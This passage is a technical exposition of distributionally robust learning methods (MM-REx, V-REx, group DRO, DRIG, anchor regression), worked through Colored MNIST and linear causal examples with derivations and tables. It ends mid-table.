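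V-REx lacks a fixed ambiguity set because its weights depend on how unequal the risks currently are. Xie and colleagues supply one by replacing the variance with the standard deviation $s$, which makes the objective $\bar R + \kappa s$ for some constant $\kappa$. This objective equals the worst-case weighted risk over all weights that add up to 1 and lie within a fixed distance of equal weights. The adversary moves the weights as far as allowed in the direction of the vector of deviations $R_e - \bar R$, which raises the weighted risk in proportion to that vector's length. For three environments, the allowed weights form a disc, while those of MM-REx form a triangle with the same centre.

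For two environments, both shapes are intervals, and the methods coincide at κ = 2α + 1. For more, the largest disc inside the MM-REx set and the smallest one around it give the bounds

$$\bar R + \frac{1+m\alpha}{\sqrt{m-1}}\,s \;\le\; \max_e R_e + m\alpha\left(\max_e R_e - \bar R\right) \;\le\; \bar R + (1+m\alpha)\sqrt{m-1}\;s.$$

The third row of the table attains the lower bound, and the fourth attains the upper bound. The two penalties differ by a factor of $m-1$, so the approximation gets looser as environments are added. Xie and colleagues call their method equivalent to MM-REx because, for any predictor, some radius makes the two values agree. But that radius depends on the predictor's risks, so with more than two environments the two methods can select different predictors.

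### The coloured-digit task

The usual test of these methods is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9). Xie and colleagues set out the construction in three steps:

1. Give each picture the label 0 for a small digit and 1 for a large one.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%. The result is the final label $Y$, so the shape of the digit matches $Y$ 75% of the time.
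3. Colour the digit red or green according to $Y$, with a certain proportion of exceptions. Colour matches $Y$ 90% of the time in the first training environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

Shape is thus a cause of the label, and colour is an effect of it. Because of the label noise, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so a method that relies on the strongest correlation will wrongly use colour. The table gives the error rates of the two simplest rules with unlimited data, assuming that both labels are equally common.

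| Rule | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 80% | Test: colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Follow the shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Group DRO picks the colour rule because its largest training risk is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the shape rule. Under MM-REx, the colour rule's objective is 0.20 + 2α(0.20 − 0.15), or 0.20 + 0.1α, while the shape rule's stays at 0.25 because its training risks are equal. MM-REx therefore picks the shape rule once α exceeds 0.5.

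At bound α, the lowest colour agreement in the extrapolated set is 0.8 − 0.1α. When α exceeds the threshold of 0.5, this falls below 75%, so shape is more reliable than colour in at least one environment in the set. No rule that combines shape and colour then has a lower worst-case error than following shape alone. The error from following shape never exceeds 0.25, and no rule can do better than 0.25 in an environment where colour agreement is between 25% and 75%.

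This takes surprisingly little extrapolation. At α = 0.6, the set contains no environment with colour agreement below 74%, yet the selected rule has the same error at 10% agreement. The set does not need to include the test environment if its worst case forces the model to use a predictor with equal risks.

In practice, networks train on a smoother loss, typically cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities instead of labels. Removing the dependence on colour then requires more extrapolation. At α = 1, the hardest environment in the set has 70% colour agreement. The best predictor for it always chooses the label that shape indicates, but it is less confident when colour conflicts with shape, so its probabilities still depend on colour. This dependence disappears only at α = 3, where the set first includes an environment with 50% colour agreement, in which colour carries no information.

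V-REx approaches the shape rule gradually. Consider a rule that follows the colour with probability $t$ and the shape otherwise. Its two error rates are 0.25 − 0.15t and 0.25 − 0.05t, and the V-REx objective is

$$0.5 - 0.2t + 0.0025\,\beta t^2.$$

The minimum is at $t = 40/\beta$ for any β above 40. At β = 400 the rule still follows the colour 10% of the time, whereas MM-REx stops using colour completely as soon as α exceeds 0.5.

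The standard-deviation version needs a κ above 2 to avoid selecting colour. Xie and colleagues suggest $1.96/\sqrt{m}$. They treat the training environments as random draws from a population, which makes the objective an upper confidence bound on the average risk in that population. For two environments this gives κ = 1.39, and colour is still selected because its objective is lower, at 0.22 against 0.25. Bounding the average risk across similar environments is a weaker goal than protecting against an environment in which the colours are reversed.

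### Negative probabilities

The test environment is an affine combination of the training environments, with weights of −7 on the first and 8 on the second. Colour agreement is −7 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.8 = 0.1, and shape agreement stays at −7 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.75 = 0.75. The same weights reproduce the entire distribution of coloured pictures and labels, because only the rate of colour exceptions varies between environments and every probability is linear in that rate. The result is therefore a valid distribution despite the negative weight.

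Other combinations are not. At α = 3 the extrapolated set runs from 50% colour agreement, at weights of (−3, 4), to 120%, at weights of (4, −3). At the upper end the four possible cases have these "probabilities":

- Shape and colour both match the label: 0.90.
- Only colour matches: 0.30.
- Only shape matches: −0.15.
- Neither matches: −0.05.

The probabilities add up to 1, but two of them are negative, so they form a *signed measure*. Sums and averages over a signed measure are still well defined, so the formula for risk still works, but the results may be meaningless as error rates. For example, the colour rule has a "risk" of −0.2 here. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that one can instead treat the weights as a reweighting of the environments' risks, which avoids negative probabilities but gives up the claim that each point in the set is a possible test environment.

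The bound α applies equally in all directions, but combinations stop being valid distributions sooner in some directions than in others. In this task, combinations towards lower colour agreement remain valid up to α = 8, where agreement reaches zero, while those towards higher agreement are valid only up to α = 1. The set must have α = 7 to contain the test environment, so it also includes combinations with up to 160% agreement, which is impossible for a real distribution.

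Krueger and colleagues illustrate the same mismatch with inputs that consist of two independent bits. The first bit equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the four training environments cover every combination of these probabilities. At α = 1/2, the set is three times as wide as the mixture set. The probability for the first bit ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, which is reasonable, but the probability for the second ranges from −0.7 to 1.7. Extrapolation thus goes furthest in the direction in which the training environments already vary most, even if the probabilities there are already close to 0 or 1. Each bit's probability stays valid up to α = 1/16, but some combinations of the two bits have a negative probability once α exceeds 1/21.

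An invalid point does not necessarily affect the solution. Suppose the set contains a genuine distribution $Q$ such that the MM-REx solution is the best predictor for $Q$, and $Q$ is a worst case for that solution. Then removing any other points leaves the solution optimal, because no predictor has lower risk on $Q$. The digit task at α = 3 satisfies this condition because the shape rule is the best rule at 50% colour agreement and its risk is no higher anywhere else. The points between 100% and 120% therefore do not affect the solution.

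Negative weights matter when the worst case is not a valid probability distribution. Under a valid distribution, lowering the loss on an example can never raise the risk. Under a signed measure, some examples have negative weight, and a higher loss on them lowers the "risk". For example, suppose 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in another were taken at night, and a model cannot get below 30% error at night but can reach 5% by day. At α = 3, the worst point in the ambiguity set has 120% night pictures and −20% day pictures, for a "risk" of 1.2 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.35. Letting the daytime error rise to 30% lowers the worst case to 0.30, so MM-REx selects a model that is worse by day and no better at night. If the ambiguity set stopped at 100% night pictures, the worst case would be 0.30 for both models, and the extra daytime errors would not lower it.

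This incentive is limited because the extrapolated set contains the training environments, so its worst-case risk can never fall below the largest training risk. No predictor can therefore score arbitrarily well by failing on examples with negative weight. Removing the invalid points from the set would be cleaner, but it requires knowing the probability of every combination of input and outcome, which is infeasible for images.

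Requiring non-negative probabilities is too strict for linear predictors with squared error, because only the second moments affect the risk, as with mixtures. The combination only needs second moments that a genuine distribution could have. In the structural example with noise variances of 10 and 20, any negative weight on the noisier environment makes the combined density negative far from the origin, where the wider distribution dominates. But at the earlier weights of (2, −1), the second moments still match those of a genuine environment with a noise variance of zero. At (3, −2), they would require a variance of −10, and the weighted risk has no lower bound and is not convex, even though each training risk is.

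### Extrapolating a penalty instead of the risk

Equal risk is a poor criterion when some environments are inherently noisier, so later work applies the same construction to other quantities. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, start from the same extrapolated set but compare the gradients of the risks. When hidden variables influence both the inputs and the outcome, the causal predictor no longer minimizes the risk in any environment. They assume an additive model in which the environments differ only in the distributions of the noise and hidden variables. Under these assumptions, the gradient of the risk at the causal predictor is the same in every environment.

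Bellot and van der Schaar's method minimizes the average risk plus a multiple of the variance of these gradients. They justify it with an upper bound on the worst-case risk over the extrapolated set. The bound consists of the average risk, a term for unequal gradients and a term for differences in the average of $Y^2$. The last two terms are multiplied by $1+m\alpha$, the factor by which extrapolation enlarges the mixture set. The bound only covers affine combinations of the training environments, which they list among the method's limitations.

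A more recent proposal concerns invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed as an alternative to worst-case training. IRM looks for a representation of the inputs on which a single final predictor is optimal in every environment. Its practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a number $\pi$ and penalizes the squared derivative of the risk at $\pi = 1$:

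$$\left(\frac{d}{d\pi} R_e(\pi f)\Big|_{\pi=1}\right)^2.$$

If the derivative is not zero, rescaling the predictions would lower the risk in that environment, so the predictor is not optimal there.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, argue that this penalty is too easy to satisfy. They prove that if the risk is smooth in $\pi$ and the total training risk is at most $\delta$, then the penalty is at most a constant times $\delta$. A large network that fits its training data using an unstable clue therefore has almost no penalty. They propose extrapolating the penalty beyond the training environments to compensate for the environments' lack of variety.

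The penalty first has to be linear in the distribution, because otherwise a weighted sum of penalties is not the penalty of the weighted distribution. If the derivative is 1 in one environment and −1 in another, both penalties are 1, but the derivative in an equal mixture is 0. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the derivative for each example before averaging:

$$J_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P_e}\!\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\pi}\,\ell(\pi f(X),Y)\Big|_{\pi=1}\right)^2\right].$$

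This is linear in $P_e$ and never smaller than the original penalty. The two risk extrapolation formulas then use $J_e$ in place of $R_e$. One penalizes the worst affine combination, $(1+m\alpha)\max_e J_e - \alpha\sum_e J_e$, and the other penalizes the sum of the $J_e$ plus a multiple of their variance. Both objectives still include the average training risk.

$J_e$ equals the original penalty plus the variance of the derivative across examples, which does not vanish for an invariant predictor if the outcome is noisy. In the structural example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the original penalty is 0 in both environments for the causal predictor $X_1$ and 4 in both for $X_2$. $J_e$ is 400 and 1,600 for $X_1$, but only 92 and 172 for $X_2$, so the linear version reverses the ranking. Extrapolating it with α = 1 widens the difference, giving 2,800 for $X_1$ and 252 for $X_2$.

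The linear penalty also has the original penalty's weakness. If each example's loss is smooth in $\pi$, the bound in terms of $\delta$ also applies to $J_e$. Extrapolation multiplies this bound by at most $1+m\alpha$, so at a fixed $\alpha$ the penalty still vanishes as the network fits its training data.

The simulations in the paper are more favourable to it because the noise in $Y$ has the same variance in every environment, while the noise in the effects of $Y$ varies. In a one-input version of the model, the causal predictor therefore has the lower $J_e$. With two similar training environments, extrapolating the worst combination reduced the mean squared error of the coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22 for the causes of $Y$ and from 0.46 to 0.21 for its effects. The true coefficients are 1 for the causes and 0 for the effects, so the fitted models still relied substantially on the effects.

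For networks trained on four image data sets, the variance version raised the average accuracy of IRMv1 from 68.2% to 69.3%, while the worst-case version lowered it to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the coloured digits. For that data set, Yoshida and Slavakis chose the settings using data from the test environment, and the extrapolated versions have one more setting to choose. They attribute the weaker result of the worst-case version to abrupt changes in which environment has the largest penalty. On the coloured digits, the worst-case version did better than the variance version with a small network but worse with a large one.

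## How well each set covers the worst case over causal interventions

A small linear model shows how much of the worst case over interventions the mixture set and the extrapolated set each cover:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,1), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,1), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,s).$$

As in the earlier example, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. This time the environments differ only in $s$, the variance of the noise in $X_2$, with $s = 1$ in the first training environment and $s = 2$ in the second. For instance, $Y$ might be the severity of an illness, $X_1$ the patient's exposure to its cause, and $X_2$ a laboratory reading from a machine that is noisier in the second hospital.

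### Four predictors and a noisier machine

Write $N_Y$ and $N_2$ for the noise in $Y$ and $X_2$. The error of a linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$Y - aX_1 - bX_2 = (1-a-b)X_1 + (1-b)N_Y - bN_2.$$

The three terms are independent, and setting $a = 1-b$ removes the first without affecting the others. That leaves the predictors $(1-b)X_1 + bX_2$, whose risk is

$$R(b; s) = (1-b)^2 + b^2 s.$$

A larger $b$ removes more of the outcome noise, which $X_2$ also contains, but adds more noise from the machine. If $s$ is known, the best $b$ is $1/(1+s)$.

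Least squares on the pooled data minimizes the average of the two training risks. This is the risk at $s = 1.5$, so $b = 0.4$. The second environment has the higher risk at every $b$ except zero, so group DRO minimizes the risk at $s = 2$ and arrives at $b = 1/3$. For the same reason, the worst case for MM-REx always puts a weight of $1+\alpha$ on the second environment and $-\alpha$ on the first:

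$$(1+\alpha)R(b;2) - \alpha R(b;1) = (1-b)^2 + (2+\alpha)b^2.$$

This is the risk at $s = 2+\alpha$, and its minimizer is $b = 1/(3+\alpha)$. The causal predictor has $b = 0$.

| Predictor | $b$ | Risk at $s = 2$ | Risk at $s = 10$ | Risk at $s = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.96 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.6 |
| MM-REx, α = 8 | 1/11 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
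| Causal predictor | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MM-REx with $\alpha = 8$ minimizes the risk at noise level $s = 10$, so no linear predictor has a lower risk there. The risk never falls as $s$ grows, so the worst case over noise levels from 0 to $2+\alpha$ is at $s = 2+\alpha$. MM-REx is therefore minimax-optimal among linear predictors for interventions that set $s$ anywhere in that range. Group DRO has the same guarantee for noise levels up to 2, the level of the noisier machine in training.

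Beyond the limit, MM-REx degrades gradually. Its risk stays below the causal predictor's while $s < 5 + 2\alpha$, which is 21 for α = 8, about twice the guaranteed range. After that, the causal predictor is better, and each extra unit of variance adds 1/121 to MM-REx's risk. For group DRO, the crossover is at $s = 5$.

A larger α moves the crossover further out, but raises the risk when the machine is good. With α = 98, the risk is 0.98 even at $s = 2$, leaving almost no advantage over the causal predictor.

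### Interventions that the guarantee leaves out

Squared error depends only on second moments, so the guarantee extends beyond Gaussian noise. For example, a machine with the original noise variance of 1 that also reads 3 units too high has noise with a mean square of 10, so every predictor in the table has the same risk on that machine as at $s = 10$.

The affine combination that MM-REx uses at α = 8 is again a signed measure with the same second moments as an actual environment, the one with $s = 10$. Under another loss, such as absolute error, their risks would not match.

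The calculation also assumes that the new noise is uncorrelated with $X_1$ and with the noise in $Y$. A machine that breaks and always reads $k$ violates this. Its "noise" is $k - Y$, which falls whenever $Y$ rises. The error of the predictor is then $bX_1 + N_Y - bk$, with risk

$$1 + b^2(1+k^2).$$

With a broken machine ($k = 0$), the risk is 1.16 for pooled least squares, 1.11 for group DRO and 1.008 for MM-REx with α = 8. The MM-REx risk is above the 0.91 that the method guarantees for noise variances up to 10. No finite α covers this intervention, because the guaranteed value $(2+\alpha)/(3+\alpha)$ is always below 1 and the risk with a broken machine is always above 1.

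The shortfall at $k = 0$ is small and shrinks as α grows. It is much larger for a machine that always reads 10, where the risks are 17.2, 12.2 and 1.83. So extrapolation has a precise guarantee for only one family of interventions, though it helps with others by reducing $b$.

### DRIG: extrapolation with a stated set of interventions

The same argument works with many variables. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method called Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). It designates one environment, numbered 0, as a reference and minimizes

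$$L_\gamma(\beta) = R_0(\beta) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \left[R_e(\beta) - R_0(\beta)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the vector of coefficients, the $\omega_e$ are fixed non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\gamma \ge 0$ sets the strength. At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. For larger γ the reference can get a negative weight, $1 - \gamma(1-\omega_0)$. The weights still add up to 1, so the objective is an affine combination of the training risks.

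Shen and colleagues assume that all the variables $W = (X,Y)$ follow linear equations $W = BW + \varepsilon_e$, with the same matrix $B$ in every environment. Only the distribution of the noise vector $\varepsilon_e$ changes. Its components may be correlated, which allows for hidden variables that influence several observed ones. Let $S_e = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_e\varepsilon_e^\top]$ be the matrix of its second moments. The key assumption is that the reference environment has the least noise:

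$$S_0 \preceq S_e \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that every linear combination of the noise terms has at least as large a mean square in environment $e$ as in the reference. Under this assumption, the objective equals a worst-case risk:

$$L_\gamma(\beta) = \max_v \, R_v(\beta) \quad \text{over all test noise } v \text{ with} \quad \mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e(S_e - S_0).$$

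The proof starts by solving the equations, which gives $W = (I-B)^{-1}\varepsilon_e$. The prediction error is therefore a linear combination $c^\top\varepsilon_e$ whose coefficients $c$ depend on $\beta$ and $B$ but not on the environment, and the risk is $c^\top S_e c$. If $M$ is the matrix on the right of the inequality, substituting the risks into the objective gives $c^\top M c$. Test noise within the bound has a risk of at most $c^\top M c$, and noise whose second moments equal $M$ has exactly this risk. The assumption ensures that such noise exists, because without it $M$ could require a negative variance.

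DRIG does not require knowing $B$ because its objective contains only training risks. The assumption does not require knowing $B$ either, because it is equivalent to the same inequality for the observed second moments of $X$ and $Y$.

In the laboratory example, the first hospital is the reference and both weights are 1/2. The bound on the mean square of the noise in $X_2$ is $1 + \gamma/2$, so DRIG with γ = 2 + 2α gives the same predictor as MM-REx. This holds for any two environments if one has the least noise, because the other has the higher risk for every predictor and MM-REx extrapolates towards it. MM-REx therefore has a guarantee at a finite penalty in this case, although Shen and colleagues state that the other invariance methods they discuss, including V-REx, have none.

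With more environments the two methods differ. DRIG fixes the weights in advance, and only the reference environment can have a negative one. MM-REx sets the weights according to the predictor's risks, with a negative weight on every environment but the worst. For $m$ equally weighted environments and γ ≥ 1, DRIG's combination belongs to the extrapolated set with $\alpha = \gamma(m-1)/m - 1$. The MM-REx objective at that α is therefore never below DRIG's, so it also bounds the risk over DRIG's interventions. But the other members of the extrapolated set need not correspond to any intervention, so MM-REx can be more pessimistic without protecting against any more interventions.

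DRIG has a different weakness when there are many environments, because its bound averages the extra noise over them. An intervention that appears in one of ten equally weighted environments counts for a tenth of its strength, so DRIG needs γ = 10 just to cover the environment where the intervention happened.

### Why the negative weight does not break convexity

When the weighted risk lost its convexity in the earlier example with varying outcome noise, the negative weight was on the noisier environment. In DRIG it is on the least noisy one, and the matrix of second derivatives is

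$$2\,\mathbb{E}_0[XX^\top] + 2\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\left(\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top] - \mathbb{E}_0[XX^\top]\right).$$

The assumption makes the second term positive semidefinite, so it can only add curvature. Shen and colleagues prove that the objective is strictly convex for γ ≥ 1 and minimize it by gradient descent.

Real data may have no environment with the least noise in every direction, and the hospital records that Shen and colleagues analysed had none. They therefore prove a version of the theorem for a group of low-noise environments, none of which has to be less noisy than the rest of the group in every direction. This version also needs a condition on which of them has the lowest risk at the solution. In a numerical check, none of 10,000 randomly generated sets of three environments had a single least-noise environment, but 3,480 met the weaker conditions. Shen and colleagues also show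 that, when these conditions aren't met, the objective lies between the worst-case risks over two sets of interventions, which are close together when the low-noise environments are similar.

### When interventions also reach the outcome

DRIG's set may also include interventions on $Y$ and on hidden variables. In one example from Shen and colleagues, $Y = 2X + \varepsilon_Y$, and the noise terms of $X$ and $Y$ each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The second environment adds shifts to both variables, with mean squares of 1.25 for $X$ and 0.06 for $Y$ and a mean product of 0.15.

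The causal coefficient is 2, and DRIG with γ = 5 gives 2.21. If the test shifts have second moments 50 times those of the second environment, the causal predictor's risk is 4.0 and DRIG's is 3.5. DRIG has the lower risk at every strength of this intervention. The shifts in $X$ and $Y$ tend to occur together, so $X$ contains information about the shift in $Y$ that the causal coefficient does not use. As γ grows, DRIG's coefficient approaches 2.12 instead of 2.

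When interventions reach every input but neither $Y$ nor the hidden variables, DRIG's solution does approach the causal predictor as γ goes to infinity.

### Anchor regression: shifts in the mean

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in *Anchor regression* (2018), is an older method of the same kind. An anchor $A$ is an observed variable that influences the system from outside, such as the season or the hospital. The method splits the prediction error into the part that $A$ predicts linearly, written $P_A(Y - \beta^\top X)$, and the remainder, and gives the first part a weight of γ:

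$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left((I-P_A)(Y-\beta^\top X)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(P_A(Y-\beta^\top X)\right)^2\right].$$

At γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error. For γ above 1, the objective adds a penalty for errors that vary systematically with the anchor.

Yang and colleagues set out anchor regression's guarantee next to DRIG's. The anchor $A$ enters the linear equations through a term $MA$, where $M$ is a matrix of fixed coefficients. At test time, an unknown vector $\delta$, independent of the noise, replaces this term. It must lie in the span of the values that $MA$ can take, and its second moments must satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] \preceq \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(MA)(MA)^\top]$. Anchor regression minimizes the worst-case risk over these shifts.

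If the anchor is the environment label, anchor regression penalizes the average error in each environment. In the laboratory example, every average is zero because the two machines differ only in their variance. The penalty therefore vanishes, and anchor regression returns the pooled least-squares value $b = 0.4$ at every γ.

Suppose instead that the second machine has the same variance as the first but reads 1 unit too high. The mean square of its noise is again 2, so for predictors without an intercept, the risks in the first table are unchanged. Anchor regression now detects the difference between the machines and coincides with DRIG. Shen and colleagues prove that the two objectives agree whenever the environments differ only by shifts in the mean and one of them is unshifted. The table gives the largest mean square of the noise in $X_2$ that each method protects against.

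| Method | Second machine noisier | Second machine reads 1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, first hospital only | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled least squares | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 2 | 2 |
| Anchor regression, strength γ | 1.5 | 1 + γ/2 |
| DRIG, strength γ (MM-REx with γ = 2 + 2α) | 1 + γ/2 | 1 + γ/2 |
| Causal predictor | no limit | no limit |

The limit for group DRO follows from the general result that, if one environment has the most noise in every direction, group DRO protects against all noise up to that environment's level. Shen and colleagues say it is unclear which interventions group DRO covers when no environment dominates the others.

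The difference between shifts in the mean and changes in variance matters more with many inputs. With one environment besides the reference, a shift in the mean reveals only one direction, however many variables it moves, while a change in variance can reveal as many directions as there are variables. DRIG can then use these two environments to protect against shifts in all of those directions.

Both guarantees are for linear equations and linear predictors. Yang and colleagues note that one can train any predictor on the DRIG objective, but that this does not extend the theorem to non-linear models.

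### Directions that no training environment moved

Suppose the two hospitals have identical machines with $s = 1$ and differ only in how much the patients' exposure $X_1$ varies. The best predictor in both is $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$, with a risk of 0.5 in each. Pooled least squares and group DRO return it, and so do MM-REx and DRIG at every strength. Its risk rises to 2.75 in a third hospital whose machine has $s = 10$, and to 25.25 if $s = 100$.

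Increasing α does not help because the training risks are already equal. In DRIG's bound, γ multiplies a matrix whose entry for the noise in $X_2$ is zero.

Extrapolation can even increase the damage from a new kind of shift. For example, the first pair of hospitals, with $s = 1$ and $s = 2$, could also have a second laboratory reading $X_3 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$ from a machine that works equally well in both. A predictor that puts less weight on the unstable reading $X_2$ puts more on $X_1$ and $X_3$. The table shows the effect if the noise variance of the $X_3$ machine later rises to 100 while that of the $X_2$ machine is 1.

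| Predictor | Weight on $X_2$ | Weight on $X_3$ | Risk when $X_3$ deteriorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.25 | 0.375 | 14.3 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.40 | 16.2 |
| MM-REx, α = 8 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 22.9 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The more a method protects against the shift in the training data, the worse it does here. In the training data, $X_3$ looks as dependable as the true cause.

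Yang and colleagues try to create the missing variety by reweighting a single data set according to the model's own predictions. This gives synthetic environments with different proportions of high and low predicted values, and they penalize differences in risk between these environments. They also combine this penalty with DRIG to protect against two kinds of shift at once.

Such reweighting changes which inputs are common but leaves the distribution of $Y$ given the inputs unchanged. It cannot reproduce the effect of a deteriorating machine, which changes what a reading implies about the illness. In the Gaussian laboratory model with one reading, both the causal predictor and the least-squares predictor have equal risk in all these synthetic environments, so the criterion alone cannot distinguish them. Yang and colleagues add an orthogonality condition to identify the causal function.

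### The best possible guarantee for unseen directions

If the training data contain no information about some directions, there should be a limit on what any method can guarantee in those directions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate this limit for linear models with shifts in the inputs.

In the hospitals that differ only in exposure, for example, a one-unit change in $X_1$ also changes $X_2$ and $Y$ by one unit, so the causal weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ must add up to 1. The training data do not determine the individual weights. They could be (1, 0), as in the model, or (0, 1), with $X_1$ acting on $Y$ only through $X_2$ and a hidden variable affecting both $X_2$ and $Y$. Weights of (2, −1) would also fit. All of these models have the same second moments in every training environment, so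 a linear analysis cannot distinguish them, even with unlimited data.

They differ once something shifts $X_2$ directly. Let $c$ be the true causal weight on $X_2$, and let the test environment add an independent shift to $X_2$ with mean square $\gamma'$. The outcome responds by $c$ times the shift and the prediction by $b$ times the shift. The risk of $(1-b)X_1 + bX_2$ is then

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma'(c-b)^2.$$

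The table gives this risk at $\gamma' = 9$.

| Predictor | $c = -1$ | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | 20.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| $X_1$ alone | 10 | 1 | 10 |

If we know only that $c$ is between −1 and 1, the worst case for a given $b$ is $(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma'(1+|b|)^2$. The best $b$ is $(1-\gamma')/(2+\gamma')$ for $\gamma'$ below 1, and zero otherwise. Ignoring $X_2$ gives the best guarantee against large shifts because the sign of its effect is unknown. But if $X_2$ is the cause, the predictor that ignores it has a risk of 10, while the one that uses half of it has a risk of 2.75 (last column).

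Kostin and colleagues derive a general formula of the same form. They split the test shifts into a part along the directions seen in training, with strength γ, and a part at right angles to them, with strength $\gamma'$. The training data identify the component of the causal coefficients along the seen directions, $\beta_{\text{seen}}$. The rest is unknown, so the method needs an upper limit $C$ on the length of the whole coefficient vector. The unknown part then has a length of at most $C_{\text{ker}} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta_{\text{seen}}\|^2}$. The worst-case risk of a predictor $\beta$, over both the test shifts and the causal models that fit the training data, is

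$$R_0(\beta) + \gamma(\beta_{\text{seen}}-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta_{\text{seen}}-\beta) + \gamma'\left(C_{\text{ker}} + \|U^\top\beta\|\right)^2.$$

Here $R_0$ is the risk in an unshifted reference environment, $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes the seen shifts, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the unseen shifts. The first two terms represent the familiar trade-off between fit and robustness, and the third is the added risk from not knowing the causal weights.

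This gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every predictor, so that risk grows at least as fast as $\gamma'C_{\text{ker}}^2$. Once $\gamma'$ exceeds a threshold, the best predictor attains this rate by putting no weight on the unseen directions. Anchor regression, DRIG and pooled least squares generally keep some weight there, of length $r$, and their worst-case risk grows at the rate $(C_{\text{ker}} + r)^2$. Anchor regression and DRIG are optimal only in the limit where the unseen shift vanishes. For larger shifts, tuning $\gamma$ closes the gap only if it happens to make $r$ zero.

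Kostin and colleagues tested their predictor on single-cell measurements of gene activity, taken after experimenters had disabled one gene at a time. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. Each training set combined unperturbed cells with cells in which one of the three input genes was disabled. The test sets contained different proportions of cells in which one of the other two input genes was disabled.

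Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test cells had the same disabled gene as the training cells. Once the test set included another disabled gene, both did worse than ordinary least squares. Their error also rose considerably with the strength of the shift, while the new predictor's error stayed fairly stable. This gap widened as the share of new interventions grew.

One possible reason robust methods did worse than least squares is that they relied more on inputs that happened to be stable in training, as with $X_3$ above, but the experiment does not test this. The results are averages over the 28 genes and three training sets, so they do not show how often the cautious predictor loses on an individual gene. The cautious predictor also needs a value for $C$, which cannot be determined from the training data, and a choice of which unseen directions to guard against. Kostin and colleagues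 suggest guarding against all unseen directions when nothing is known about the test shifts.

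## When extrapolation recovers the invariant predictor

MM-REx can fail to recover the causal predictor even when the training environments vary in every direction that matters. In the laboratory example with noise levels of 1 and 2, its weight on the effect of $Y$ is $1/(3+\alpha)$, which shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero. On the coloured digits, the dependence on colour disappears at α = 3. The difference comes from the gradients of the training risks. For now, we assume that the noise in $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment, so that the causal predictor has equal risks across environments.

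### A gradient test

Take an equal-risk predictor with parameters $\theta^*$ and risk $r$ in every training environment, and let $g_e = \nabla R_e(\theta^*)$ be the gradient of the risk in environment $e$. A small step $d$ away from $\theta^*$ changes that risk by about $g_e \cdot d$. Because the risks start out equal, every allowed choice of weights is a worst case at $\theta^*$, and the step changes the MM-REx objective by about

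$$\max_\lambda \; \Big(\sum_e \lambda_e g_e\Big) \cdot d.$$

MM-REx can stop at $\theta^*$ only if no step makes this negative. The vectors $\sum_e \lambda_e g_e$, taken over all allowed weights, form a closed convex set. If zero lies outside the set, a plane separates the two, and a step at right angles to that plane lowers every weighted risk at once. So MM-REx can stop at $\theta^*$ only if

$$\sum_e \lambda_e g_e = 0 \quad \text{for some weights with} \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1, \;\; \lambda_e \ge -\alpha.$$

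For group DRO the weights must be non-negative, which gives back the earlier stationarity condition.

A predictor that passes the test is stationary but not necessarily optimal. It is optimal if it also minimizes the weighted risk $\sum_e \lambda_e R_e$ for the weights that cancel the gradients. Any other predictor then has a weighted risk of at least $r$, so its worst-case risk is also at least $r$. If this weighted risk is convex, the stationary predictor is guaranteed to minimize it, but negative weights can make it nonconvex.

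For the coloured digits, suppose that shape and colour each indicate a label, coded as +1 or −1, and that a logistic model sets the log-odds of +1 to $a$ times the shape value plus $b$ times the colour value. The best predictor that ignores colour has $a = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $b = 0$, so it gives the label indicated by shape a probability of 75%. At this predictor, the derivative of the log loss with respect to $a$ is zero in every environment, because 75% is the correct probability. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $-0.375(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the rate at which colour matches the label.

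| Colour agreement in training | Derivatives with respect to $b$ | Weights that cancel them | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | −0.300 and −0.263 | −7 and 8 | 7 |
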